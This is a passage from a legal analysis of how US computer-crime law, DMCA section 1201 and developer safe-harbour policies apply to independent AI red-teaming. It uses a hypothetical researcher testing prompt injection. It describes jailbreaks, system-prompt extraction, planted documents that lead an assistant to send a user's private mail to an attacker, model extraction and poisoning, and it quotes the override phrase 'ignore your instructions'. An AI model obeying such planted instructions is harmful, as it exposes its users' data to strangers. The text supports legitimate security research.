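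| Tampering with a model before others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting ordinary bugs in the surrounding software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The paper predicted that the Supreme Court would take the narrow view, and the Court largely did. The narrow column is the better guide today, though the question about contracts remains unanswered. The paper also argued that the narrow view would improve security. Criminals seldom obey terms of service, but researchers who read them may give up a useful test, and a company that can't rely on its terms has more reason to build proper defences.

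**Jailbreaks and hidden information.** Three of the four authors wrote the 2024 analysis, and they were less confident about language models than they had been about image recognition. They concluded that one could reasonably argue that many of these attacks violate the CFAA, even in good-faith testing. The difficulty is defining the "areas" of a language model. A typical product has a box for user text, an input filter, hidden instructions from the developer (the system prompt), the model itself, and an output filter. The user is clearly allowed to type in the box, but it is unclear whether she enters another area when her text gets something out of the model that the filters should have stopped.

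Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for both answers to whether coaxing a secret out of a model exceeds authorised access. Some passages describe exceeding access as entering a forbidden area. On that reading, the user has not exceeded her access, and Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into telling him the secret. Other passages refer only to obtaining information from an off-limits area, which she might do through the text box alone. The paper also suggests that treating the model as one large database, with no separate areas, would widen liability. It seems at least as likely to narrow liability, because there is no off-limits area for a customer who may use the only one.

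Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, goes further, arguing that bypassing a model's content restrictions is access without authorisation. He calls this prompt injection, though most of his examples are jailbreaks. He reasons that code limits what the model may produce, so a user who deliberately gets round it has passed a gate. He compares the technique with SQL injection, which the computer-crime scholar Orin Kerr considers illegal. He also argues that text the model writes on request is still information obtained from a computer. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, are much more doubtful that developers can use the CFAA to control how people use their models.

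Kilovaty's argument is weak for an ordinary jailbreak. One of his examples is a model that writes a social media post encouraging drunk driving. That post did not exist until the user asked for it, whereas SQL injection usually opens existing records that the attacker is not allowed to see. Kilovaty acknowledges that Kerr's distinction between a real barrier and a "speed bump" is hard to apply to current AI systems. His comparison works better when the user extracts a hidden system prompt or private training data, which the developer held and tried to keep secret.

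Applying the CFAA to a plain-English prompt also raises a constitutional objection. Albert and colleagues think that punishing someone under the damage offence for typing "ignore your instructions" could restrict protected speech, and that a court might read the statute narrowly to avoid this problem. But a court might equally compare a prompt to computer code, which gets less protection when it makes a machine do something. No court had decided the question when they wrote.

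Prompt injection through a document or web page also raises the question of who accessed the computer. The attacker writes the instructions, but somebody else's assistant reads and acts on them, usually while that person is doing something innocent. For this reason, Albert and colleagues consider the attacker less likely to be liable. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, describes a legal gap in which the attack succeeds without anyone technically exceeding their authorised access.

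A ruling in August 2026 gives this view some support. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser has an AI assistant that shops on Amazon through the user's account. Cooley reports that the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity because "access" means entering a computer system, and the user had entered Amazon's, using the assistant as her tool. The assistant worked through the user's machine, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it said that a more autonomous assistant might lead to a different result.

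It would be risky to rely on that ruling in a case about a planted document. Perplexity's users had asked the assistant to shop, whereas the victim of a prompt injection has not asked her assistant to send her files to a stranger. A court could reasonably decide that the attacker, not the victim, was using the assistant as a tool. The ruling also does little to protect a researcher who tells an AI agent to probe someone's website, because it suggests that the person who instructs the agent is the one accessing the site.

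**Model extraction.** Siva Kumar and colleagues thought extraction was lawful under the narrow view because the researcher only draws inferences from answers she is entitled to receive. This still seems right. Carlini and colleagues, for example, calculated a layer of OpenAI's models from the paid interface's answers, without opening any file that held it. A developer could reply that the weights were off limits however someone obtained them. Kilovaty notes that the access offence can become a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000, as a commercial model's weights surely are. Contract and trade-secret claims are separate risks, and probably larger ones for anyone who publishes a working copy of the model.

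Poisoning is the clearest candidate for the damage offence. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours of release because users had taught it to post racist remarks. Siva Kumar and colleagues see this kind of deliberate corruption as impairing a system's integrity. If the attacker instead plants bad examples on a public website and a developer later collects them, the developer arguably does the transmitting that the offence requires, and Albert and colleagues are unsure whether a court would hold the attacker responsible. A researcher can avoid the question by poisoning a copy of a model on her own machine.

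The 2020 conclusion on making a model do a different task now looks too severe. A customer who gets an image classifier to count squares misuses it briefly but doesn't change it for anyone else. In their later work, Albert and colleagues put more weight on whether the effect lasts or reaches other users. By that standard, a jailbreak confined to one conversation causes no damage, but a test that changes a shared memory or slows the service for others might.

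A test that returns another user's conversations or files carries the most legal risk under the access offence. The vendor has normally separated its customers' accounts in code, and customers know they may open only their own. The offence requires intention, so a single accidental disclosure should not be enough, but repeating the test to see how much more data it returns would be hard to describe as an accident.

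### Lawsuits so far

There is no known CFAA lawsuit or prosecution against a good-faith researcher for testing an AI system. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024, developers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms.

The first suits over prompt injection have been between competitors. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search tool for medical questions, sued the Canadian company Pathway Medical in February 2025 under the CFAA and several other laws (OpenEvidence, 2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway of making dozens of prompt-injection attacks to learn how the tool worked, and of posing as a medical provider in Florida to get access. Pathway denied copying the tool and, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt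 Injection*, claimed that OpenEvidence had opened accounts on Pathway's platform under false pretences to benchmark it.

OpenEvidence filed similar suits in June 2025 against Doximity and Veracity Health. It dropped the Pathway case after Doximity bought Pathway, but planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It then settled with Veracity. In the Doximity case, a federal judge in Massachusetts has let the computer-fraud and contract claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*.

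That ruling lets OpenEvidence try to prove its case, but does not establish that prompt injection violates the CFAA. The court may never have to decide that question, because if a competitor got in by pretending to be a doctor, it may have lacked authorisation before it entered any prompts. The case still suggests a legal risk for researchers who use false credentials, particularly where the vendor admits only verified professionals.

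In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss much of the *New York Times*'s copyright suit and said that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke its terms. OpenAI argued this in its defence and did not bring a computer-crime claim, but Albert and colleagues treat it as a sign of how a developer might describe a researcher's prompts.

Security researchers outside AI have faced lawsuits. In 2008, the Boston transit authority sued students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over a planned conference talk on flaws in its fare system. It argued that the talk would transmit information that damaged a computer. The judge thought this was probably a misreading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the case settled without a full ruling. Albert and colleagues cite an online archive of decades of legal threats against security researchers. A threat in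 a private letter leaves no court record, so the absence of lawsuits over AI testing is weak evidence that nobody has been warned off.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

Federal prosecutors follow *9-48.000*, the chapter on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in the Department of Justice's internal manual. The department added the current policy in May 2022, and the manual showed no later revision as of May 2026.

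Under the policy, prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the defendant entered one that was closed to her in all circumstances. She must also have known the facts that made her access unauthorised. For the department's own prosecutors, this settles much of what *Van Buren* left open. They may not bring a charge solely because someone broke the terms of a web service open to the general public, whether free or paid, if people can register without staff approval. Most consumer chatbots fit that description.

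Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The policy's definition of such research, which HackerOne later borrowed, sets requirements for its purpose, the care taken and the use of results. This protection matters most when a researcher has crossed a technical boundary, because prosecutors should already not bring an unauthorised-access case against someone who has only broken a chatbot's terms, whatever her motives.

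Two other parts of the policy are less favourable to researchers. A technical barrier can help show that a defendant knew she was not allowed in, even if the barrier didn't work. A prosecutor might argue that a developer's instruction to a model to keep its system prompt secret is such a barrier. The department will also treat access as unauthorised once the owner has clearly withdrawn permission, for example in a written demand to stop that the person has received and understood. A researcher who continues a previously lawful test after such a demand may therefore be committing an offence.

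The policy's definition is limited to security flaws, so it may leave out studies of bias. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne asked the department to explain how it applies to AI, but the department had issued no such guidance by January 2026. The gap matters more when a bias study requires getting past a technical control, because the rule on terms of service already covers a researcher who uses an ordinary account.

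A defendant cannot enforce the policy in court, because the manual states that it creates no rights for anyone in litigation with the United States. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue and state prosecutors can still bring charges.

### State law

Every state has its own computer-crime law. California's matters most here because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there. The state's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act covers access and the taking of data "without permission", and both companies and prosecutors can bring cases under it. It defines access more broadly than the CFAA, but Cooley notes that Amazon's claim under it against Perplexity was likely to fail for the same reason as its federal claim.

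Other claims under the Californian law have been allowed to proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit* (2025) describes a celebrity-biography website that accused an influencer-marketing website of bypassing technical measures to scrape its data. A federal judge found that the allegation was enough to state a claim. A developer might describe its content filters as technical measures too, but the same objections would apply as under the CFAA.

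### The law and Dana's tests

Dana's own tests on Alder's assistant look lawful under the CFAA. She paid for the account, both mailboxes are hers, and the only private messages the assistant revealed were ones she had made up. The result is the same under either reading of *Van Buren*, because she didn't enter a closed area or obtain anything from one. Nothing suggests that she impaired the service. Without a violation, Alder has no claim under the CFAA, even if it spends $20,000 on a fix.

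If Alder's terms forbid customers to test its safeguards, Alder might have a claim for breach of contract, but it would have to show what harm the tests caused to recover more than a token sum. The breach would support a CFAA claim only if a court resolved the question left open in footnote 8 in Alder's favour and treated a ban on testing as a closed gate. The Justice Department would not prosecute on that theory.

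Her position would be less certain if she used the same weakness to make the assistant reveal Alder's system prompt. Alder would have an arguable case if obtaining forbidden information is enough to break the law, but a weaker one if the law requires entry into a forbidden area, because she would only have typed into a box that Alder gave her. She could probably show the weakness just as well with her own messages, and if so, extracting the prompt would add legal risk for little benefit.

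Dana would take a far greater risk by putting the document in a real customer's mailbox. If the customer's assistant sent her private mail, she could argue that the customer's own software had accessed it, but a court would have to excuse her for deliberately obtaining a stranger's messages. The department's policy gives access to another person's account as an example of conduct it may prosecute. Her good-faith defence would also be weaker because she could have run the test harmlessly. If a stranger's email turned up by accident while she was testing her own account, she should stop, keep no copy and tell Alder.

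She could test Birch's and Cedar's assistants in much the same way, by opening an account with each in her own name and using only her own data. If Birch sold its assistant only to licensed lawyers, falsely claiming to be one would be uncomfortably close to what OpenEvidence accuses Pathway of doing. If Cedar noticed her tests and wrote to withdraw her permission to use its service, she would have to stop, even if its only reason was to keep the flaw from being found.

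## Copyright law's ban on circumvention and AI research

A test that is lawful under the CFAA can still violate section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 mainly to protect films, music and software from piracy. Section 1201 forbids people to get past the digital locks on copyrighted works. Because copyright covers software, the ban can apply to someone who breaks a program's encryption only to look for bugs. Researchers asked for an exemption for AI testing in the 2024 review of the law. The Copyright Office refused, but for reasons that make most tests of hosted chatbots look safer under section 1201 than researchers had feared.

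### What section 1201 forbids

A technological protection measure is a control, such as encryption or a password, that restricts access to a copyrighted work. The statute covers a measure if, in normal operation, it requires some information or process to be applied with the copyright owner's authority before anyone can access the work. The encryption on a film disc qualifies because only licensed players have the keys. Circumventing a measure means decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority.

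Ordinary copyright law deals with what people do with a work, such as copying or altering it. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) explains that the DMCA can raise a separate question of whether someone circumvented an access control. If an engineer buys a thermostat and decrypts its software to look for bugs, reading the code infringes nothing, and any copy she makes for study may well be fair use, the doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. But she has still circumvented an access control, and courts disagree about whether that alone violates the DMCA. The Federal Circuit required some connection between the circumvention and infringement in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), but the Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010).

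A company harmed by circumvention can sue and claim $200 to $2,500 for each act without proving its losses. Circumvention is a crime only when it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. That probably excludes most academics, though a prosecutor might argue that it includes someone hoping for a bounty.

It can be unclear whether a lock on an AI system protects anything that copyright covers. Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights are largely not copyrightable. If they are right, breaking the encryption on a file that holds only weights would not violate section 1201. Relying on this argument would be unwise, because developers usually supply weights together with ordinary code, which copyright protects.

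### How exemptions are granted

The statute contains a few permanent exemptions, including one for security testing that requires permission from the computer's owner or operator. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions for particular classes of work, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Anyone may petition for one. The Office groups the petitions into classes and takes three rounds of comments, from supporters, then opponents, then supporters again. It must also consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy.

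Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is harming people's ability to make non-infringing uses of a work, or is likely to do so within three years. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) describes the standard of proof in its final rule for the 2024 round as a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. However valuable the research is, supporters must show that the ban on circumvention, and not something else, is the obstacle to it.

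The Librarian cannot allow the distribution of circumvention tools, which separate parts of section 1201 forbid. GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) points out that this applies even to tools whose use an exemption allows. A researcher may therefore break a lock lawfully but be unable to publish the program she used, which makes her result harder for others to check. GitHub hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, and in 2025 it received more circumvention complaints than in any earlier year it has reported on, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). GitHub says a few very large takedowns may explain the increase.

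The process also takes petitioners a lot of work. Weinberg (2026), in *Unbalanced Interests*, estimates that in 2023 and 2024 dozens of organisations spent thousands of hours writing thousands of pages to ask permission for activities that copyright law already allowed. Security research is one of his examples.

### The existing exemption for security research

The Librarian first granted an exemption for good-faith security research in 2015, and HackerOne and the Justice Department take their definition of good faith from its text. The exemption lets a researcher circumvent the locks on software in a device she has lawfully acquired, or on someone else's computer if the owner or operator has authorised the work.

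Until 2021, the exemption also depended on complying with every other law, so a researcher could have lost her protection under copyright law because of a dispute over the CFAA. As GitHub reports, the Office removed that condition. The other laws still apply, but breaking one no longer removes the exemption.

The exemption works reasonably well for AI that runs on a customer's own device. Suppose Alder releases an encrypted version of its assistant that runs entirely on a phone. Dana buys a phone with the assistant installed and decrypts the software to find out whether it exposes private messages. She is investigating a security flaw on a device she owns, which is what the exemption is for. If she decrypts the same software in the same way to find out whether the assistant writes colder replies to people with foreign names, she is probably not protected, because she isn't looking for a security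 flaw.

In a post on the 2024 ruling, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which hosts the Hacking Policy Council, lists other kinds of testing with the same problem, including tests for inaccuracy, toxic language, synthetic intimate images and output that infringes copyright. The exemption mentions "safety" as well as security, but only in its condition on how researchers use their results, not in its condition on the purpose of the research.

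For a hosted model, the condition about devices matters more than the purpose of the test. Dana doesn't own Alder's servers, so if a test did require her to get past a lock on them, she would need Alder's authorisation even to look for a security flaw. A company that has authorised a test is unlikely to sue over it, so the exemption gives her little extra protection on hosted models, where most AI testing takes place.

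### The request for an AI exemption

The first petition came from Jonathan Weiss of Chinnu, Inc., a security consulting company. According to LexBlog, he asked that researchers be allowed to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely" to examine bias in them. Weiss argued that AI increasingly makes decisions that affect people's daily lives, so its fairness concerns society as well as engineers. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reported that his was one of nine new exemptions proposed by late August 2023. The Copyright Office sorted them into seven classes and made generative AI research Class 4.

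The request broadened as others joined it, and by the time of the decision, supporters wanted an exemption "for the purpose of conducting 'trustworthiness' research on AI systems". Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes the final rule as saying that this included research on output that is biased, sexually explicit or infringes copyright. The wider wording better matched what AI researchers do but made the class harder to define, because almost any fault in a model's output could bear on its trustworthiness.

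HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, supported the request. So did a group of academics including Kevin Klyman, who filed comments in March 2024. In a letter that August, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) cited the many signatures on an open letter on the subject as evidence that unclear law was likely to deter research. The signatures are good evidence that researchers were worried, but weaker evidence that section 1201, rather than contracts or account bans, deterred them.

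HackerOne and AACS LA, which licenses the encryption on Blu-ray discs, both took part in the Class 4 hearing transcribed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). AACS LA had no chatbot of its own, and was probably concerned that an exemption for computer programs in general could also cover the software in disc players, giving people a lawful reason to break the encryption on films.

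NTIA supported enabling AI trustworthiness research, along with repair and digital preservation. The Justice Department and some members of Congress sent letters calling for specific legal protections for AI research, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The department's support carried some weight because the department prosecutes criminal violations of section 1201. Its letter also in effect acknowledged that existing protections did not clearly cover this work. But the Copyright Office has to apply the statutory test for exemptions, and neither the department nor NTIA can overrule it.

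### Why the Copyright Office refused

In October 2024, the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full. Perlmutter accepted that the trustworthiness of AI systems was important. Her main objection, as Law360 quotes her, was that the harms supporters described "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. An exemption therefore "would not ameliorate their concerns", according to Levy in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*.

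If a company suspends a researcher's account for testing its AI assistant, an exemption from copyright law's ban on circumvention would not oblige the company to restore the account, and it would not cancel the contract the researcher agreed to when signing up.

Perlmutter also thought the rulemaking was the wrong place to settle the issue, and suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. Ritti (2024), in *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*, quotes the Office's view that section 1201 is "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies".

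The supporters' best answer is that uncertainty also causes harm. A researcher who receives a letter threatening a DMCA claim may stop work even if the claim would fail, and an explicit exemption would let her lawyer reply in one paragraph. The Office still has the better reading of the statute, which allows exemptions where the ban itself impedes lawful use. Otherwise, petitioners could seek an exemption from section 1201 for anything a company might wrongly threaten to sue over.

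### Why supporters called it a partial win

To explain why an exemption would not help, the Office had to consider which AI tests involve circumvention at all. It concluded that several common ones do not. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists three techniques that the Office placed outside section 1201:

- using prompt injection or jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after the vendor has banned or suspended the old one
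- getting round rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time.

The treatment of jailbreaks fits the statute's wording well, because a protection measure has to control access to a copyrighted work, whereas a safeguard normally controls what a model writes in reply. As under the CFAA, a prompt that extracts existing material, such as a long hidden system prompt or a passage from a copyrighted book in the training data, is a harder case, because the developer could argue that its safeguards were meant to restrict access to that material. The Center says only that the listed techniques "alone" do not violate section 1201.

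In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, written for HackerOne, Cohen said the ruling had lessened the legal risk for independent researchers. Some risk remains, because the Office's view may persuade a judge but doesn't bind the courts, and a company can still bring a claim that it would probably lose. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, therefore overstated the ruling's effect when he told Security Magazine that good-faith researchers could now use these techniques "without fear of reprisal under DMCA". The Center is more cautious, saying that researchers "may not be liable" and may have grounds to dismiss threats of DMCA claims as bogus.

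The clarification also applies only to section 1201. Opening a second account after a ban could still breach the vendor's terms or count as unauthorised access under the CFAA. Getting round a rate limit could count as damage under the same act if it slows the service for other customers.

The ruling gave no new protection to tests that do involve breaking a lock. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that section 1201 probably still forbids researchers from breaking encryption or digital rights management (software that restricts how people use a work) for AI research unrelated to security. That would include Dana's bias test on the encrypted phone assistant, but not her prompt injection against the hosted assistant. Few AI researchers need to break encryption today, because they can query hosted models through an account or download models whose weights are public. The restriction would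 matter more if developers moved more of their closed models onto phones, cars and household devices.

### The 2027 proceeding

The next round has begun, with new exemptions due to take effect in October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office stopped accepting petitions on 24 August 2026 and published its proposals on 28 October. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions. The Register intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew enough opposition to require a full review.

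The exemption for security research is among those due for renewal. Blaze and Bellovin filed one petition for it, and Specter filed another. The exemption will last until October 2030 unless the Librarian departs from the Register's advice. Renewal keeps the existing terms, so it would not extend the exemption to bias or other non-security flaws.

It is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an exemption for AI research. The Office has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions, together with the disputed one on medical devices, into ten classes, but its summary names only the one on software repair. In April, GitHub was still asking developers which section 1201 issues it should prioritise, according to Help Net Security, which noted that the 2024 petition on AI had failed. An AI exemption could not come through the simpler renewal process, because there is none to renew.

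If AI research is among the ten classes, its supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. Opponents must respond by 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. After the 2024 decision, supporters would be unlikely to succeed with more reports of suspended users or blocked prompts. They would do better to find researchers who gave up a specific study of bias or harmful output because it required them to break encryption on a device they owned.

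## What a developer's safe harbour promises

The Copyright Office refused an exemption for AI research because the researchers' troubles came from companies' control over their own platforms. A company can give up part of that control by promising not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued for both promises. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The paper's 23 authors, mostly academics, described obstacles they had met in their own work.

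### Bans, suspensions and invitations

In early 2024, the terms of service for the main AI products, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection (which made the chatbot Pi) and Midjourney (which makes an image generator), prohibited jailbreaks and other ways round a model's safeguards. The companies meant to deter abuse, but researchers who tested the safeguards broke the same rules. The company could then close their accounts, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, or sue them.

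Longpre and colleagues knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so nobody else can check how many cases there were or what led to them. The case they describe involved a co-author, the artist Reid Southen. He and Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", meaning it produced close copies of existing images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and replacing an account was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. In its terms, Midjourney warned that if a user's knowing infringement cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You".

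"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" concludes, from conversations among its authors and with colleagues, that fear of suspension affected what people studied. A researcher might pick a milder attack than the one that worried her, or share her results only with close contacts. Many waited to see what happened to the first researchers who went ahead. Most of the work was on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax, and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test without an account.

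The authors acknowledge that they heard only from people who had done such research anyway, which leaves out anyone who gave up. On the other hand, they were campaigning for a change, and the many jailbreak studies they cite show that plenty of researchers carried on. Their paper is good evidence that companies forbade this work and sometimes punished it, but it can't show how much research the companies prevented.

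Some companies ran researcher access programmes, which gave selected outsiders permission to test a model, and sometimes free credits or a closer look at how it worked. OpenAI and Meta had one, Anthropic had a limited version, and Google, Inflection and Midjourney had none. The companies chose who got in, and often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected. The authors also had a strong impression that it helped to know someone at OpenAI. A researcher without contacts could wait for an answer that might never come, or test without permission and risk losing her account.

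### How seven companies compared

Longpre and colleagues read the published policies of seven companies and recorded what each promised researchers and how it enforced its rules on users. The seventh was Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.

| Company and system | Legal safe harbour | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users reasons | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Security and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
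| Google, Gemini | None | No | In general terms | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Security only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | None | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Security only, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | Permits adversarial testing, but makes no legal promise | No | No | No |

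No company protected all good-faith research. Anthropic and Meta were the sole judges of good faith, so a researcher could follow every rule and still not know whether she was protected. OpenAI's promise was the broadest, and it had added the part about academic safety research in January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper. The scope was still vague, and OpenAI did not reply when the authors emailed to ask which research its usage policy exempted.

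The comparison is inconsistent about Google. The paper's table gives the company no safe harbour, but the text lists it among those that have bug bounties "and even safe harbors". The comparison is also based on what companies had published, which can differ from what they do. Midjourney, for example, had an appeals process, yet it had suspended researchers most often of the four companies.

The policies have changed since then. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) noted that Anthropic had started paying for reports of new jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous topics, but still found no major developer with comprehensive protection. By October 2026, users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could all appeal against a suspension, but the companies had not published a common time limit for deciding appeals, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có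 thể khóa tài khoản*, a guide from the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức.

### The two commitments

Longpre and colleagues drafted two voluntary commitments for companies, one of them legal. In the legal commitment, the company promises not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It also treats the research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws, gives up any DMCA claim for bypassing its technical protections, and waives the terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith.

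In return, the researcher accepts the usual duties of security research, including an embargo that normally lasts 90 days. The scope is much wider than that of ordinary security research. It includes any behaviour the company's usage policy forbids, so a researcher could test whether a chatbot writes hate speech as well as whether it leaks email.

The most important condition, in the authors' view, is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. If a dispute reached court, the researcher would have to show that she had followed the rules, and the court would decide.

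In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues described the safe harbour as "indemnifying" research. Indemnifying someone normally means covering her losses, but under the draft, a researcher sued by a third party would still have to pay her own lawyer. When they published the paper at a machine-learning conference that July, they changed the word in the abstract to "protecting", which is more accurate.

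Under the technical commitment, the company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts engaged in good-faith research, and not to limit research because it might harm the company's interests. It also promises independent review of applications for access, a transparent appeal against any suspension, and reinstatement if the research turns out to have been in good faith. A researcher's requests may look exactly like an abuser's, so the paper proposes two ways for someone outside the company to help tell them apart.

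One option is to have outside organisations approve researchers for access in advance. These could be universities, non-profits or public bodies such as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power and other resources. Each organisation would have its own credentials for querying the model, so the company could trace any misuse to the organisation that had approved the user. Meta had already used a similar arrangement to share social media data with outside researchers through the University of Michigan. The paper concedes that this approach would work badly if companies accepted only a few partners or left out their critics.

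The alternative is to review suspensions afterwards. In the paper's more detailed sketch, a researcher registers her project beforehand, giving her name, institution, the account she will use, the forbidden topics she will touch on and the dates. If the company's monitoring flags the account, staff look for a registration. If they find none, they may suspend the account. Otherwise, they check that she belongs to a recognised institution, that her requests match her plan and that she has kept to the disclosure rules. If the company is still worried, it may suspend the account, but it must explain why to her institution. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and should get an answer within a set time, such as 30 days.

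This would be much better than suspension without explanation, but the check on institutions is a mistake. Unlike the legal commitment, which depends on what a researcher does, this sketch depends partly on who employs her. Dana works alone and would fail the check however careful she was. Southen might have failed it too, as the paper lists him without an affiliation. A university could sponsor such people, but it would be responsible for any misuse and have little reason to take the risk. The company could get most of the same information by checking a researcher's identity and plan, without asking for an employer.

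### The social media precedent and the open letter

The idea of a legal safe harbour for this kind of research came from a dispute over social media. Facebook's terms forbade users to collect data automatically or to open accounts just for research, two of the main ways to find out what the site shows to different people. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, asked Facebook to exempt public-interest research that respected users' privacy. Facebook considered the request for months, then refused, saying it couldn't distinguish good-faith uses of these methods from bad ones.

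In 2020, Facebook told two researchers at New York University to shut down a browser plug-in that volunteers used to share the adverts Facebook had shown them. When the researchers declined, Facebook suspended their accounts, which also cut off their access to its database of political adverts.

In *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed legislation instead. Its draft bill would rule out civil claims and criminal liability for certain research if the purpose was to inform the public, the researcher protected users' privacy and the project didn't materially burden the platform. Anyone could rely on it, with or without credentials, and a court would decide whether a project qualified. Three senators copied the safe harbour almost word for word into their own draft bill.

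The institute's bill probably wouldn't have saved the New York researchers' accounts, because it let platforms keep their technical barriers and add new ones. That gap matters more for AI, because researchers can often read social media posts without the company's help, but only the person who queries a chatbot sees its answers, and querying it usually requires an account. The technical commitment of 2024 was meant to fill the gap.

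More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that Longpre and colleagues published with their paper. According to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), the letter asked for a legal safe harbour for research that follows established disclosure rules, and for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access. The request about access was milder than the commitment in the paper, since it relied on the reviewers to prevent "counterproductive account suspensions" and did not ask for appeals or reinstatement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later took up the letter's argument, saying that a safe harbour would help build evidence on AI risks.

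### HackerOne's statement for AI research

HackerOne (2026) turned part of the idea into a standard text in January of that year. Its customers can add the text to their disclosure programmes and display a badge showing that they have. Johnson reported that Cohen, HackerOne's legal chief, thought companies should do the groundwork themselves without guidance from the Justice Department, much as the security industry did before the department adopted its 2022 charging policy.

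Suppose Alder adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. Alder first declares that good-faith AI research is authorised, which removes the main basis for a CFAA claim. Such research includes testing or evaluating an AI system for a flaw, a vulnerability or an "unintended outcome", so it covers Dana's prompt injection. It also seems to cover tests for bias, which security-only definitions exclude.

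Alder then promises not to sue Dana or report her for such research, even if she bypasses technological measures that protect the system. The last clause covers claims under the DMCA. Alder doesn't specify whom it might otherwise report her to, but the natural reading includes the police.

Alder also exempts the research "on a limited basis" from any terms of service that would interfere with it. Presumably this means the exemption covers only the research, so Dana would still have to pay her subscription. But the phrase is undefined, and a company that disliked a particular test could argue that the exemption didn't cover it.

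If someone else takes legal action against Dana, Alder will take steps to make it known that she acted in good faith, provided she asks and Alder has the information. A letter to that effect could be useful evidence, but it would not pay for her defence.

Finally, the statement applies only to AI systems that Alder owns or controls. This limit matters more for AI systems than for ordinary software, because many companies build assistants on a model they rent from someone else. If Alder does this, it can authorise tests of its own application but not of the rented model. Dana can hardly test the application without also testing the model, since the planted text has to pass through the application to the model before anything goes wrong. The model's developer could then object that she had broken its rules, despite Alder's promise.

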